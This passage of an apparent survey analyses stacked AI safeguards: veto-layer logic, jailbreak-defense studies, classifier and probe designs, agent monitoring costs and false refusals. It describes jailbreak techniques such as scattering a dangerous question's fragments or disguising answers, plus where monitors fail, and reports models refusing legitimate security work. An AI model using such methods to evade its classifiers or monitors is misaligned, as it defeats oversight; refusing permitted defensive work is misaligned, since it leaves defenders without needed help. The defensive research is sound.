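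The comparison of rules with judges covers only two very different kinds of layer. Many real stacks include something in between, such as a small trained classifier or a probe, and Yang tested neither. Each layer in the study also evaluated the same action, so the results don't cover stacks in which one layer changes what the next receives.

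## Do safeguards interfere with one another?

An added layer can make a stack miss more of the requests it should catch if the layer rewrites requests or changes the model's behavior, but not if it only blocks requests.

### What a veto layer guarantees

Suppose a developer adds a veto layer to an existing stack. The old layers receive the same requests as before and still block everything they used to block. The new layer may block some of what they let through. Any harmful request that gets past the larger stack would therefore also have got past the smaller one.

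The notation for joint miss rates, in which M is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, gives the same result. A stack of n layers misses a request only when M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ = 1. Adding a layer multiplies this product by 0 or 1, which can turn a miss into a catch but not the reverse. So on any fixed set of requests, the joint miss rate falls or stays the same, however poor the new layer is and however much it overlaps with the others. The order of the veto layers doesn't affect which requests the stack blocks.

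Adding a layer gives attackers no new way through, even if they know about it, because any prompt that gets past the larger stack would also have gotten past the smaller one. The measured miss rate could still rise if attackers switched from prompts the new layer catches to prompts it misses.

For harmless requests the effect runs the other way: another veto layer can add false refusals but can't remove any.

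The guarantee fails if the new layer changes another layer's input. A layer that paraphrases requests to break up jailbreaks might also remove the wording that the next filter would have recognized. The guarantee also fails if the new layer changes how the model answers, because the output filter then checks different text. A cascade can break it too, if a developer puts a fast classifier in front of a slower one that used to check every conversation. The slower classifier then no longer checks the harmful conversations that the fast one wrongly marks as safe.

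People can undo the guarantee even when the layers don't interact technically. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and the developer adds a veto layer that catches half of whatever reaches it. The joint miss rate falls to 5%. If the developer then loosens the filter to reduce false refusals, and it misses 25%, the joint rate rises to 12.5%, which is worse than the original filter's 10% alone. Sagan warned about this kind of risk-taking by people who rely on added protections.

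### Seven safeguards around an older model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack in which some layers alter what others receive, unlike in Yang's study. Their main model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and they repeated the work on Llama 2, a more cautious model of the same size and year. For each arrangement of safeguards, they used an automated search to look for wordings of 100 harmful requests that would get past the active layers. They ran the search three times with different random starts, making 300 attempts per arrangement. They also sent 100 harmless requests, written to resemble the harmful ones.

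The table shows how each safeguard performed alone on Vicuna. The last column counts every harmless request that got no answer, including those the model itself declined.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | Classifies the request and the answer | 3% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several copies with altered characters and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
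| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Safety instruction | Tells the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 39% |

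Only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and results with the other five safeguards were indistinguishable from results with no safeguard. The weakness of those five was specific to this attack. For example, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that adds unnatural text, but none of the fluent prompts from the new search.

Five of the seven are veto layers. The other two, the safety instruction and the aggregator, change how the model produces its answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

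### Three questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that researchers often treat as one:

- Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
- Do two layers fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attack on the assembled stack succeed?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An attacker might get the same dangerous instructions past a filter with one prompt and past a guard model with another, even though the guard model would have caught the first prompt and the filter would have caught the second. To use the formula for the joint miss rate, we need to know whether the layers miss the same prompts. A developer who wants to know how safe the product is needs to know whether attacks get through the whole stack.

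For the question about goals, they needed to control for how repeatable the attack was. Some goals are easy to reach and others are hard, so two layers can appear to share weaknesses even if neither does anything. They therefore ran the search repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguards and compared which goals it reached each time. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. A correlation between two layers is evidence of shared weaknesses only if it is clearly above that level.

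No pair did. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, a small margin given that the three comparisons behind the 0.62 figure ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Adjusting for how easily the search reached each goal on the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation among these pairs. The layers were far from independent, but their shared failures could not be traced to any particular combination of methods in this experiment. Pairs with the guard model had correlations near zero because the guard model blocked almost everything, which left little to compare.

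Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every layer. Four of the seven layers each let at least 770 through and returned the model's own answer. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked nothing, so their results had a correlation of 1, which could be mistaken for an identical blind spot. Including the unprotected model in the comparison exposes this mistake, and the researchers recommend doing so in any such test.

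### What happened when the layers ran together

To predict how many attack goals would get past the full stack, the researchers counted those for which the search had got past every layer separately. To predict how many harmless requests the stack would refuse, they counted those that at least one layer had refused by itself. They then tested the stack directly.

| Stack on Vicuna | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
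|---|---|---|
| Six layers without the guard model, predicted | 47% | 56% |
| Six layers without the guard model, measured | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers, predicted | 2% | 60% |
| All seven layers, measured | 2% | 83% |

Without the guard model, the stack let through ten percentage points more attacks than predicted. It still did better than its best single layer, the aggregator, which let through 65%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the layers.

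Their repeatability control suggests that chance in the attack search explains at least part of the result. They also attacked four pairs of layers, including the likelihood filter with the token-anomaly filter. Both are veto layers that blocked almost none of the attack prompts, so they had no way to weaken each other. Yet the pair let through 72% of attacks when the prediction was 65%. Chance can produce a gap of this size. If two runs against a model with no safeguards each reached 74% of the goals, with a correlation of 0.62, both would reach the same goal only about 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of the time. A prediction built this way counts a goal as protected whenever one run misses it, and with six runs there are more chances to miss. The result is a good reason to attack the assembled stack instead of adding up separate tests, but it is weak evidence that the layers interfered.

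The evidence from harmless requests is much stronger because the researchers sent fixed requests, without any search. In all three runs, the seven-layer stack refused all 60 requests that at least one layer had refused alone, plus another 23 that no layer had refused alone. Veto layers cannot produce those 23 extra refusals, so the two layers that alter the model's behavior are the likely source. The safety instruction makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator then shows it several garbled copies of the request. Together they could produce refusals that neither causes alone. The guard model was not responsible, since the stack without it still refused 26 more requests than predicted. Removing the instruction and the aggregator one at a time would test this explanation.

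The full stack refused 398 (99.5%) of a separate set of 400 harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The predicted rate was already 90%, mainly because 86% were refused with the safety instruction alone.

For a developer, the most useful comparison is between the full stack and the guard model alone. The guard model let through 9 of 300 attacks and refused 26 of the 100 harmless requests. The full stack let through 7 attacks and refused 83 harmless requests. The difference of two attacks is too small to show that the extra layers helped, but the increase in refusals is large.

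The guard model isn't enough on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a different search program with about a thirtieth of the budget. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguards and 19% of the time against the guard model, which had been the best layer in the main test. The safety instruction, which had been useless in the main test, was the most effective layer against this search, cutting its success rate to 7%. The full stack's 2% comes from the main search, so it doesn't show how the stack would do against this one.

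### When an altering layer may help attackers

The effect of an altering layer can depend on the model. The aggregator, for example, relies on small changes breaking a jailbreak, so that most of the altered copies lead to refusals. On Vicuna, it lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 54% on the same prompts.

The defense did not help on Llama 2. Attack prompts that the search had tailored to the aggregator succeeded 42% of the time without the defense and 53% of the time with it. This difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but the defense could plausibly have made the attacks more successful. If altering the characters disrupts the model's refusals more than it disrupts the jailbreak, the model will comply with most copies of the prompt, and the aggregator will return a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have withheld.

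Tests on Llama 2 showed little about the rest of the stack. Without safeguards, only about 15% of attacks on the model succeeded, and it already refused half of the harmless requests. With all seven layers, none of 300 attacks succeeded, and the model answered none of the harmless requests, as predicted. Because the prediction was already zero, the tests could not have detected extra refusals caused by interference.

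### A more favorable study of combinations

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) found that well-chosen combinations of defenses stop most attacks with little loss of usefulness. From 19 attacks, they selected five that worked well on unprotected models and tested them against combinations drawn from 15 defenses. Some defenses block requests, some modify them, and some block answers. The results below show how much, on average, guards that block requests reduced the success of the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

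| Guards on the request | Cut in attack success |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard | 86.7% |
| All three | 94.2% |
| All three and a filter for improbable text | 95.4% |

Protection rose every time Luo and Han added a guard, as the veto argument predicts, and the same was true of guards on the answer. But the guards missed some of the same attacks. If the three named guards failed independently, together they would let through 0.46 × 0.299 × 0.201, or about 2.8% of the original attack success, while the measured figure was 5.8%. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over attacks and models.

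The order of layers mattered when they modified the request, though it would not have mattered for veto layers. One layer adds a reminder to act responsibly, and another adds examples of harmful requests being refused. Alone, the reminder cut attack success by 18.1% and the examples by 12.1%. Together, they cut it by 21.9% when the reminder came first and by 30.5% when the examples came first.

The modifying layers also reduced usefulness more together than their separate results would suggest. Luo and Han had a judge model score answers to ordinary requests by comparing them with a reference model's. The reminder lowered this score by 6.7% and the examples by 1.5%, a total of 8.2%. Together they lowered it by 9.7% in one order and by 13.9% in the other, which gave better protection. By contrast, all four answer guards together lowered the score by 9.1%, only slightly more than the 8.3% from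 the guard that lowered it most on its own.

For systems where security matters most, Luo and Han recommend two request guards, the reminder and three answer guards. This stack cut attack success by 97.4% and usefulness by 9.2%. They also recommend a smaller stack with the same request guards, two answer guards and no reminder. It cut attack success by 94.6% and usefulness by 7.8%.

Picking the best of many combinations can make the winners look better than they are, so the researchers retested their recommendations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with mostly new harmful requests. The larger stack cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It rejected 7.6% and 8.0% of 250 harmless requests chosen because they look risky, while the smaller stack rejected 8.0% and 7.2%. Adding the reminder and another guard changed the number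 of rejections by at most two in 250, far less than the 23 in 100 that appeared in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack.

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of layers explains much of the difference. Luo and Han dropped the combinations that hurt usefulness most, then looked for the best protection among the rest, so their recommended stacks consist mostly of capable guard models. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose their seven layers in advance to cover different methods, and five of those layers did nothing against the main attack. Their guard model alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%, a 96% reduction, which is close to what Luo and Han's best stacks achieved. Both studies found that good guard models work, but they differ on what the other layers contribute.

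They also used different attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search adapted to the safeguards it faced, while Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models. Luo and Han acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses, so their figures for protection are probably too high for a determined attacker. The choice of attacker can make a large difference, as with the guard model that let through 3% of attacks from one search program and 19% from another.

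The usefulness figures also measure different things. A score for ordinary requests can fall by 9% even when many requests on sensitive subjects are refused, because few ordinary requests involve those subjects. Alotaibi and Ahmed's harmless requests were a harder test because they were close counterparts of harmful ones. Their thresholds also carried over poorly to these requests. They set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests.

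Neither study searched for the best complete stack. Luo and Han chose the best defenses of each kind separately before combining them, and they point out that modifying requests could affect how well an answer guard performs. Two defenses that look mediocre alone might therefore work better together than the ones Luo and Han chose.

### Conflicts between protections trained into a model

Developers also train protections into the model. Each round of training changes the same underlying numbers, so a new protection can damage an old one, and the veto guarantee does not prevent this. Researchers found such conflicts in image classifiers before they studied them in language models.

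Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to test three ways of proving who owns a model or its data in combination with two other protections. One is a watermark, which the owner adds by training the model to give odd answers to a secret set of images. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, interferes with the watermark because the model has to memorize those images. Models with only the watermark gave the expected answers to 97% to 99% of the secret images, compared with 12% to 36% for models that also used differential privacy.

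The watermark survived adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, but made that training less effective. The share of altered images that the model classified correctly fell from 69% to 51% on one set of images and from 82% to 65% on another. In all, three of the six pairs conflicted. The one proof of ownership that does not change the model's training conflicted with neither protection. Weakening the settings did not give a good compromise. Training the watermark separately from the private data restored the watermark on two of the three image sets, though whether the full privacy guarantee still holds for a model trained that way is debatable.

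A protection can also raise a risk that it was never meant to address. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed these side effects and proposed that many come from how closely a model fits or memorizes its training data. For example, adversarial training can make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing these interactions, states that there is still no comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind them.

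Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, identified two causes of conflict. A later defense may overwrite changes made by an earlier one, or it may remove something the earlier one relies on, as differential privacy does to the watermark. They used these causes to develop a short series of questions for predicting whether two defenses will work together. On 30 untested combinations of defenses for image classifiers, the method had an accuracy of 86%, averaged over working and conflicting combinations. The simpler rule that defenses are compatible only if they act at different stages scored 36%. A developer could check a proposed AI layer for the same two causes of conflict before running a full test.

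Language models show similar side effects. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how an added defense affected other risks in 32 models, such as harmful answers, social bias and leaks of private data. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, they found a statistically significant change in a risk that the defense did not target, and most of these changes were increases. Sometimes the increase did not show up in response to simple questions but did under a determined attempt to extract data.

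In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied two defenses in sequence to six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They tested 144 ordered combinations. In 57, the later defense reduced the risk it targeted but undid some of the improvement from the earlier one. The loss varied widely and exceeded a tenth of that improvement in 31 of the 57. In 81 others, the later defense further reduced the risk that the earlier one targeted.

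These outcomes were hard to predict because they depended on details. Training one small Llama model to forget private data raised the success rate of harmful requests from 46.7% to 51.0% after one kind of safety training, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after another. Reversing the order of two defenses could also remove a conflict. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

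They also compared the changes that each defense made to the model's internal activations in 11 cases. In all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened, the later defense had partly reversed the earlier change. In the three where it held, the two changes pointed the same way. A possible remedy is to penalize such reversals during training, which prevented the loss in all six conflicts they tried and kept about 97% or more of the later defense's benefit. Trained-in protections that conflict can therefore still be combined, provided that developers test the old protection again after adding a new one.

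### How far results from small models carry over

The veto argument rests on logic, so it holds for models of any size, but the measured rates may not. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that their work does not establish the same pattern for leading models, commercial stacks or attacks spread over several messages. Luo and Han's results on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite suggest that newer models may be less easily confused by an extra instruction. However, those models are also small, and Luo and Han tested them with reasoning switched off.

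Current products still contain layers that alter the response, such as OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary and Anthropic's switch to a less capable model for some biology questions. Only tests on those products can show whether these layers help or hinder the ones that follow.

Interference that lets attacks through is hard to measure on a strong system because so few attacks succeed. Luo and Han largely left out the most advanced commercial models after attacks on them almost never worked in trial runs. False refusals are easier to study because harmless requests are plentiful. A developer can send the same few thousand harmless requests to each layer alone and then to the full stack, and count those that only the full stack refuses, which should be zero if the stack contains only veto layers.

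## What the layers cost in computing and refused requests

Nearly all the requests that a safeguard checks are harmless. The developer still has to pay for checking them, and users lose time when a layer stops one by mistake. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on computing costs and mistaken refusals for two generations of classifiers that keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

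### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first generation. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language, which they called a constitution. They had a language model generate example requests and answers for each topic, then trained two classifiers on the examples. The input classifier checked the user's request. The output classifier checked only Claude's answer, updating its score with every token (a word or part of a word) so it could stop an answer midway.

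The aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. A novice who can't check the answers would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon.

Sharma and colleagues tested a strict prototype and a more practical version, and the best-known results come from different versions. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype for bounties of up to $15,000. None of their reports contained answers to all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product.

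The practical version used an expanded list of harmless topics, new thresholds and classifiers built from a smaller model. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks on a synthetic test about chemical weapons from 86% to less than 5%. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of real conversations refused. The rise in refusals was a net 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

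The researchers tested this version against a prepared set of attacks, not against people who could adapt to it, so the 4,720 hours of testing are little evidence about a system that refuses so few requests. The refusal rate also depends on the subjects covered. When the researchers used the same methods with a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

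They also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the human testing. With only its trained refusals, Claude gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore caught three quarters of what the other layers let through, although both classifiers came from the same constitution. The starting rate was low because testers had often reworded the questions until little harm was left in them, so even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%.

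### Merging two partial views

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a dangerous question across a long, innocent-looking text, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. The input classifier receives only the fragments. In an obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling the chemicals "food flavorings". The answer looks like a recipe to the output classifier, which doesn't receive the request that explains the disguise.

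These tricks also make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found this little reassurance, because the gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers could find a method that harms the answers less.

They redesigned the system in three steps and had people attack it after each one. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

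| System | Model guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

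In the first step, a single exchange classifier replaced the two separate ones. It reads the request, then keeps checking the request and answer together as Claude writes. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt as before. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

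These counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each attempt had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about one time in four. The evidence is stronger if we combine all three later systems, which all examine the whole exchange. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, and a difference this large from the old system would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Both calculations are rough because testers refine their attacks from one attempt to the next.

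The systems also differed in more than the number of classifiers. They guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. More importantly, the old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier that replaced it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger model to check the answers, which is also why the exchange classifier used 50% more compute.

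Still, the result supports part of the case for simplicity. The attacks exploited the division between two layers that each checked only half of a conversation. Using one classifier to check both halves made the attacks harder without increasing refusals of real traffic. The result does not show that one layer is always better than two. Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier could work alongside a separate output classifier, but they chose the simpler design and did not test the combination.

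### How a cascade saves money

The second step was a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier, about a third the size of the main one, reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to the main classifier. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier uses about 77% of that.

The whole step cut computation by a factor of 5.4, partly through the cascade and partly because Anthropic had built the main classifier from a newer model and made its software more efficient. The new main classifier alone would have cut computation by a factor of three, so the cascade contributed roughly a factor of two.

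False refusals accumulate in a stack of layers that can each refuse a request. In this cascade, false refusals fall and misses accumulate, because the system refuses an exchange only if the small classifier flags it and the main one agrees. Suppose the small classifier misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the main one misses 5% of those it receives. The cascade then misses 1% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95%, compared with the 5% that the main classifier would miss if it read everything.

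The developer accepts this small loss in order to use much less computing, and can limit it by setting the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag anything even slightly suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal testing. In the bounty program, testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before, and no single attack got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

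### Adding a probe

In the third step, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. For each token, the probe calculates a score from the activations inside Claude:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are weights learned in training, and b is a constant. Claude already computes the activations to generate its response, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues, using Google's open Gemma models as an example, estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

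Such a simple formula needs careful training. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens in a row. Harmful exchanges also often begin harmlessly. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so a standard method would train the probe to give high scores to harmless openings. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe's own score was highest. An opening that the probe scored as harmless then had little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carried a heavy penalty.

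When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%, so a low score from one can offset a high score from the other. On real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 units on the scale above, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. It uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. If the old system added about 24% to the compute needed to run Claude, as Sharma and colleagues reported for theirs, the new one would add less than 1%.

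The human testing can't show whether the probe also made the system safer. In about 1,736 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But a system as vulnerable as the first cascade would have done at least this well about half the time. Testers also had more help in these last two rounds, including sample questions with their scoring guides, and Anthropic had replaced four of the eight target questions.

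Cunningham and colleagues got better evidence from a separate test, in which they ran their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. Combining the two worked substantially better than either alone, while combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller text classifier gave only a modest gain. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's scores did, even though the probe was trained on another classifier's labels.

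Yang's comparison of rules with language-model judges left open how a probe would perform as a second layer. This test suggests that a probe reading a model's activations can catch attacks that a text classifier misses. The result probably overstates the combination's performance somewhat, because the researchers chose each classifier's weight using the same exchanges on which they tested the combination. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did.

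The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% on real traffic. The final system also refused more than the two before it. Differences in traffic could explain part of this, since Anthropic measured the systems at different times and on different models. These figures include correct refusals as well as mistakes, so they set an upper limit on false refusals.

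### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They process only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's probe covers the whole exchange.

Their main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and a simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a 100-token request for an attack barely changes the average when it is buried in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. Training on long prompts helped but took 22 times as much computing. The probe the researchers selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as the classifier.

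| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

A probe that judges a prompt by its single worst passage is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long prompt, because it checks more passages. One rejected design caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

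Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade. It accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the computing, though the margins of error overlap. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can flag a request without a second model checking it.

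Two very different teams found that a probe backed by a language model can match the language model's accuracy with a small fraction of the computing. Neither team solved the problem of determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense. A LessWrong review, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), adds that both systems target misuse by people, so neither deals with a model that learns in training to evade its own probe.

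### Monitoring agents costs more

OpenAI reports a much higher overhead for monitoring its own models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, though it varies substantially between tasks. The monitoring covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

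OpenAI's system is also a cascade, but a longer one. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated stages before any human response: activation probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a fuller automated investigation. The probes run on every token, as Anthropic's does. The later stages have a harder job than judging one conversation, because they have to follow an agent's actions and reasoning over a long task and look for data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat the safeguards. That probably explains much of the difference in cost, although OpenAI does not break the 20% down by stage.

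Monitoring that uses 20 units of computing for every 100 units of monitored work takes up a sixth of the combined total, and OpenAI does not monitor all of its computing in this way. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) therefore overstates the share when it describes the percentage as giving a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing other models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek.

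Besides using computing power, the tighter safeguards delayed training and required OpenAI's staff to respond to alerts. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so a false alarm that they can't rule out in time can stop an expensive experiment.

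Checks also take time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a chip built for small models could return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, about 38 times faster than a current Nvidia processor. The Nvidia chip would therefore take up to about 40 milliseconds per check, and an agent that waited for a check before each of 1,000 actions would lose up to about 40 seconds. The faster figure comes from simulations by the company designing the chip, and the chip has not been manufactured yet.

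### Who gets refused

A safeguard with a low average refusal rate can still refuse a small group of users often. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14.09% of harmless security requests. If security requests made up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 14.09%, or about 0.44%, but security workers would have about one request in seven flagged. Their actual rate may be lower, because experts chose the security requests in the test for their resemblance to attacks.

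Google's researchers deliberately accepted this imbalance. To set their thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security requests a weight of 2. A rise of one percentage point in flagged ordinary requests therefore counted as much as a 25-point rise in flagged harmless security requests. This weighting makes sense for a product with a vast number of ordinary users, but the people whose work looks most like an attack bear most of the risk of false alarms.

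A job that takes many requests is more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each harmless security request had a 6.71% chance of being flagged by the selected probe, independently of the others, an analyst who sent 20 would have a 75% chance of at least one flag. The developer can respond to a flag without refusing the request, but one refusal at the wrong step can delay an investigation.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based language model to help investigate, but the model refused, according to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). Switching to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run, delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that few other organizations could have switched so easily, and that attackers don't face this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

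Bianco works for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products and services. Cisco therefore has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they can't rely on the large AI developers in a crisis. The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can slow a real response to an attack, but the article gives no figures for how often models refuse defenders or how long the delay lasted.

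*Fuck your AI safeguards*, a November 2026 post on the software blog ./techtipsy, describes the same problem on a smaller scale, and its writer has less commercial interest in the matter. The writer, a product engineer, asked Anthropic's Claude Code to look for simple security problems in their own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The engineer instead used an open model, GLM 5.3, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the result. This is one angry account without Anthropic's side, but the outcome is plausible because a system that sees only text can't easily tell whether the person asking owns the software.

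If attackers can get the same help from an unrestricted model, a layer prevents less harm than its catch rate suggests, while its false refusals hurt legitimate users just as much. Bianco thinks open models have already closed most of the gap in reasoning. The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities that only the guarded model has, which developers have the most reason to guard.

### Verified access

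Developers have responded with verified-access programs, such as OpenAI's for vetted life-science organizations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for giving advanced AI to people who defend computer systems while they have what may be a temporary advantage over attackers. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work.

A verification program lets a developer keep strict settings for unknown users without applying them to everyone. Suppose a stack of safeguards refuses 10% of harmless security requests, and 70% of those requests come from people who could get verified. If they all do, and their refusal rate falls to 1%, the average falls to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. The other 30% of requests, perhaps from students, hobbyists and small firms, would still be refused 10% of the time.

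Verification also burdens legitimate users. The ./techtipsy post complains that applicants to Anthropic's program must wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data storage, and may still be turned down. Each condition has a plausible security purpose. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, and stored data lets investigators review what an account did. But the conditions are a lot to ask of someone who wants to fix one line of code, and a company in the middle of an attack can't wait several days for approval, so the program is useful to it only if it applied beforehand.

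Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse them and to keep a fallback model ready, or to use one that doesn't refuse at all. That would solve the defender's immediate problem, but it would also move the work to a model that the original developer's classifiers, monitors and account reviews don't cover.

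## Does running more layers cause more mistakes?

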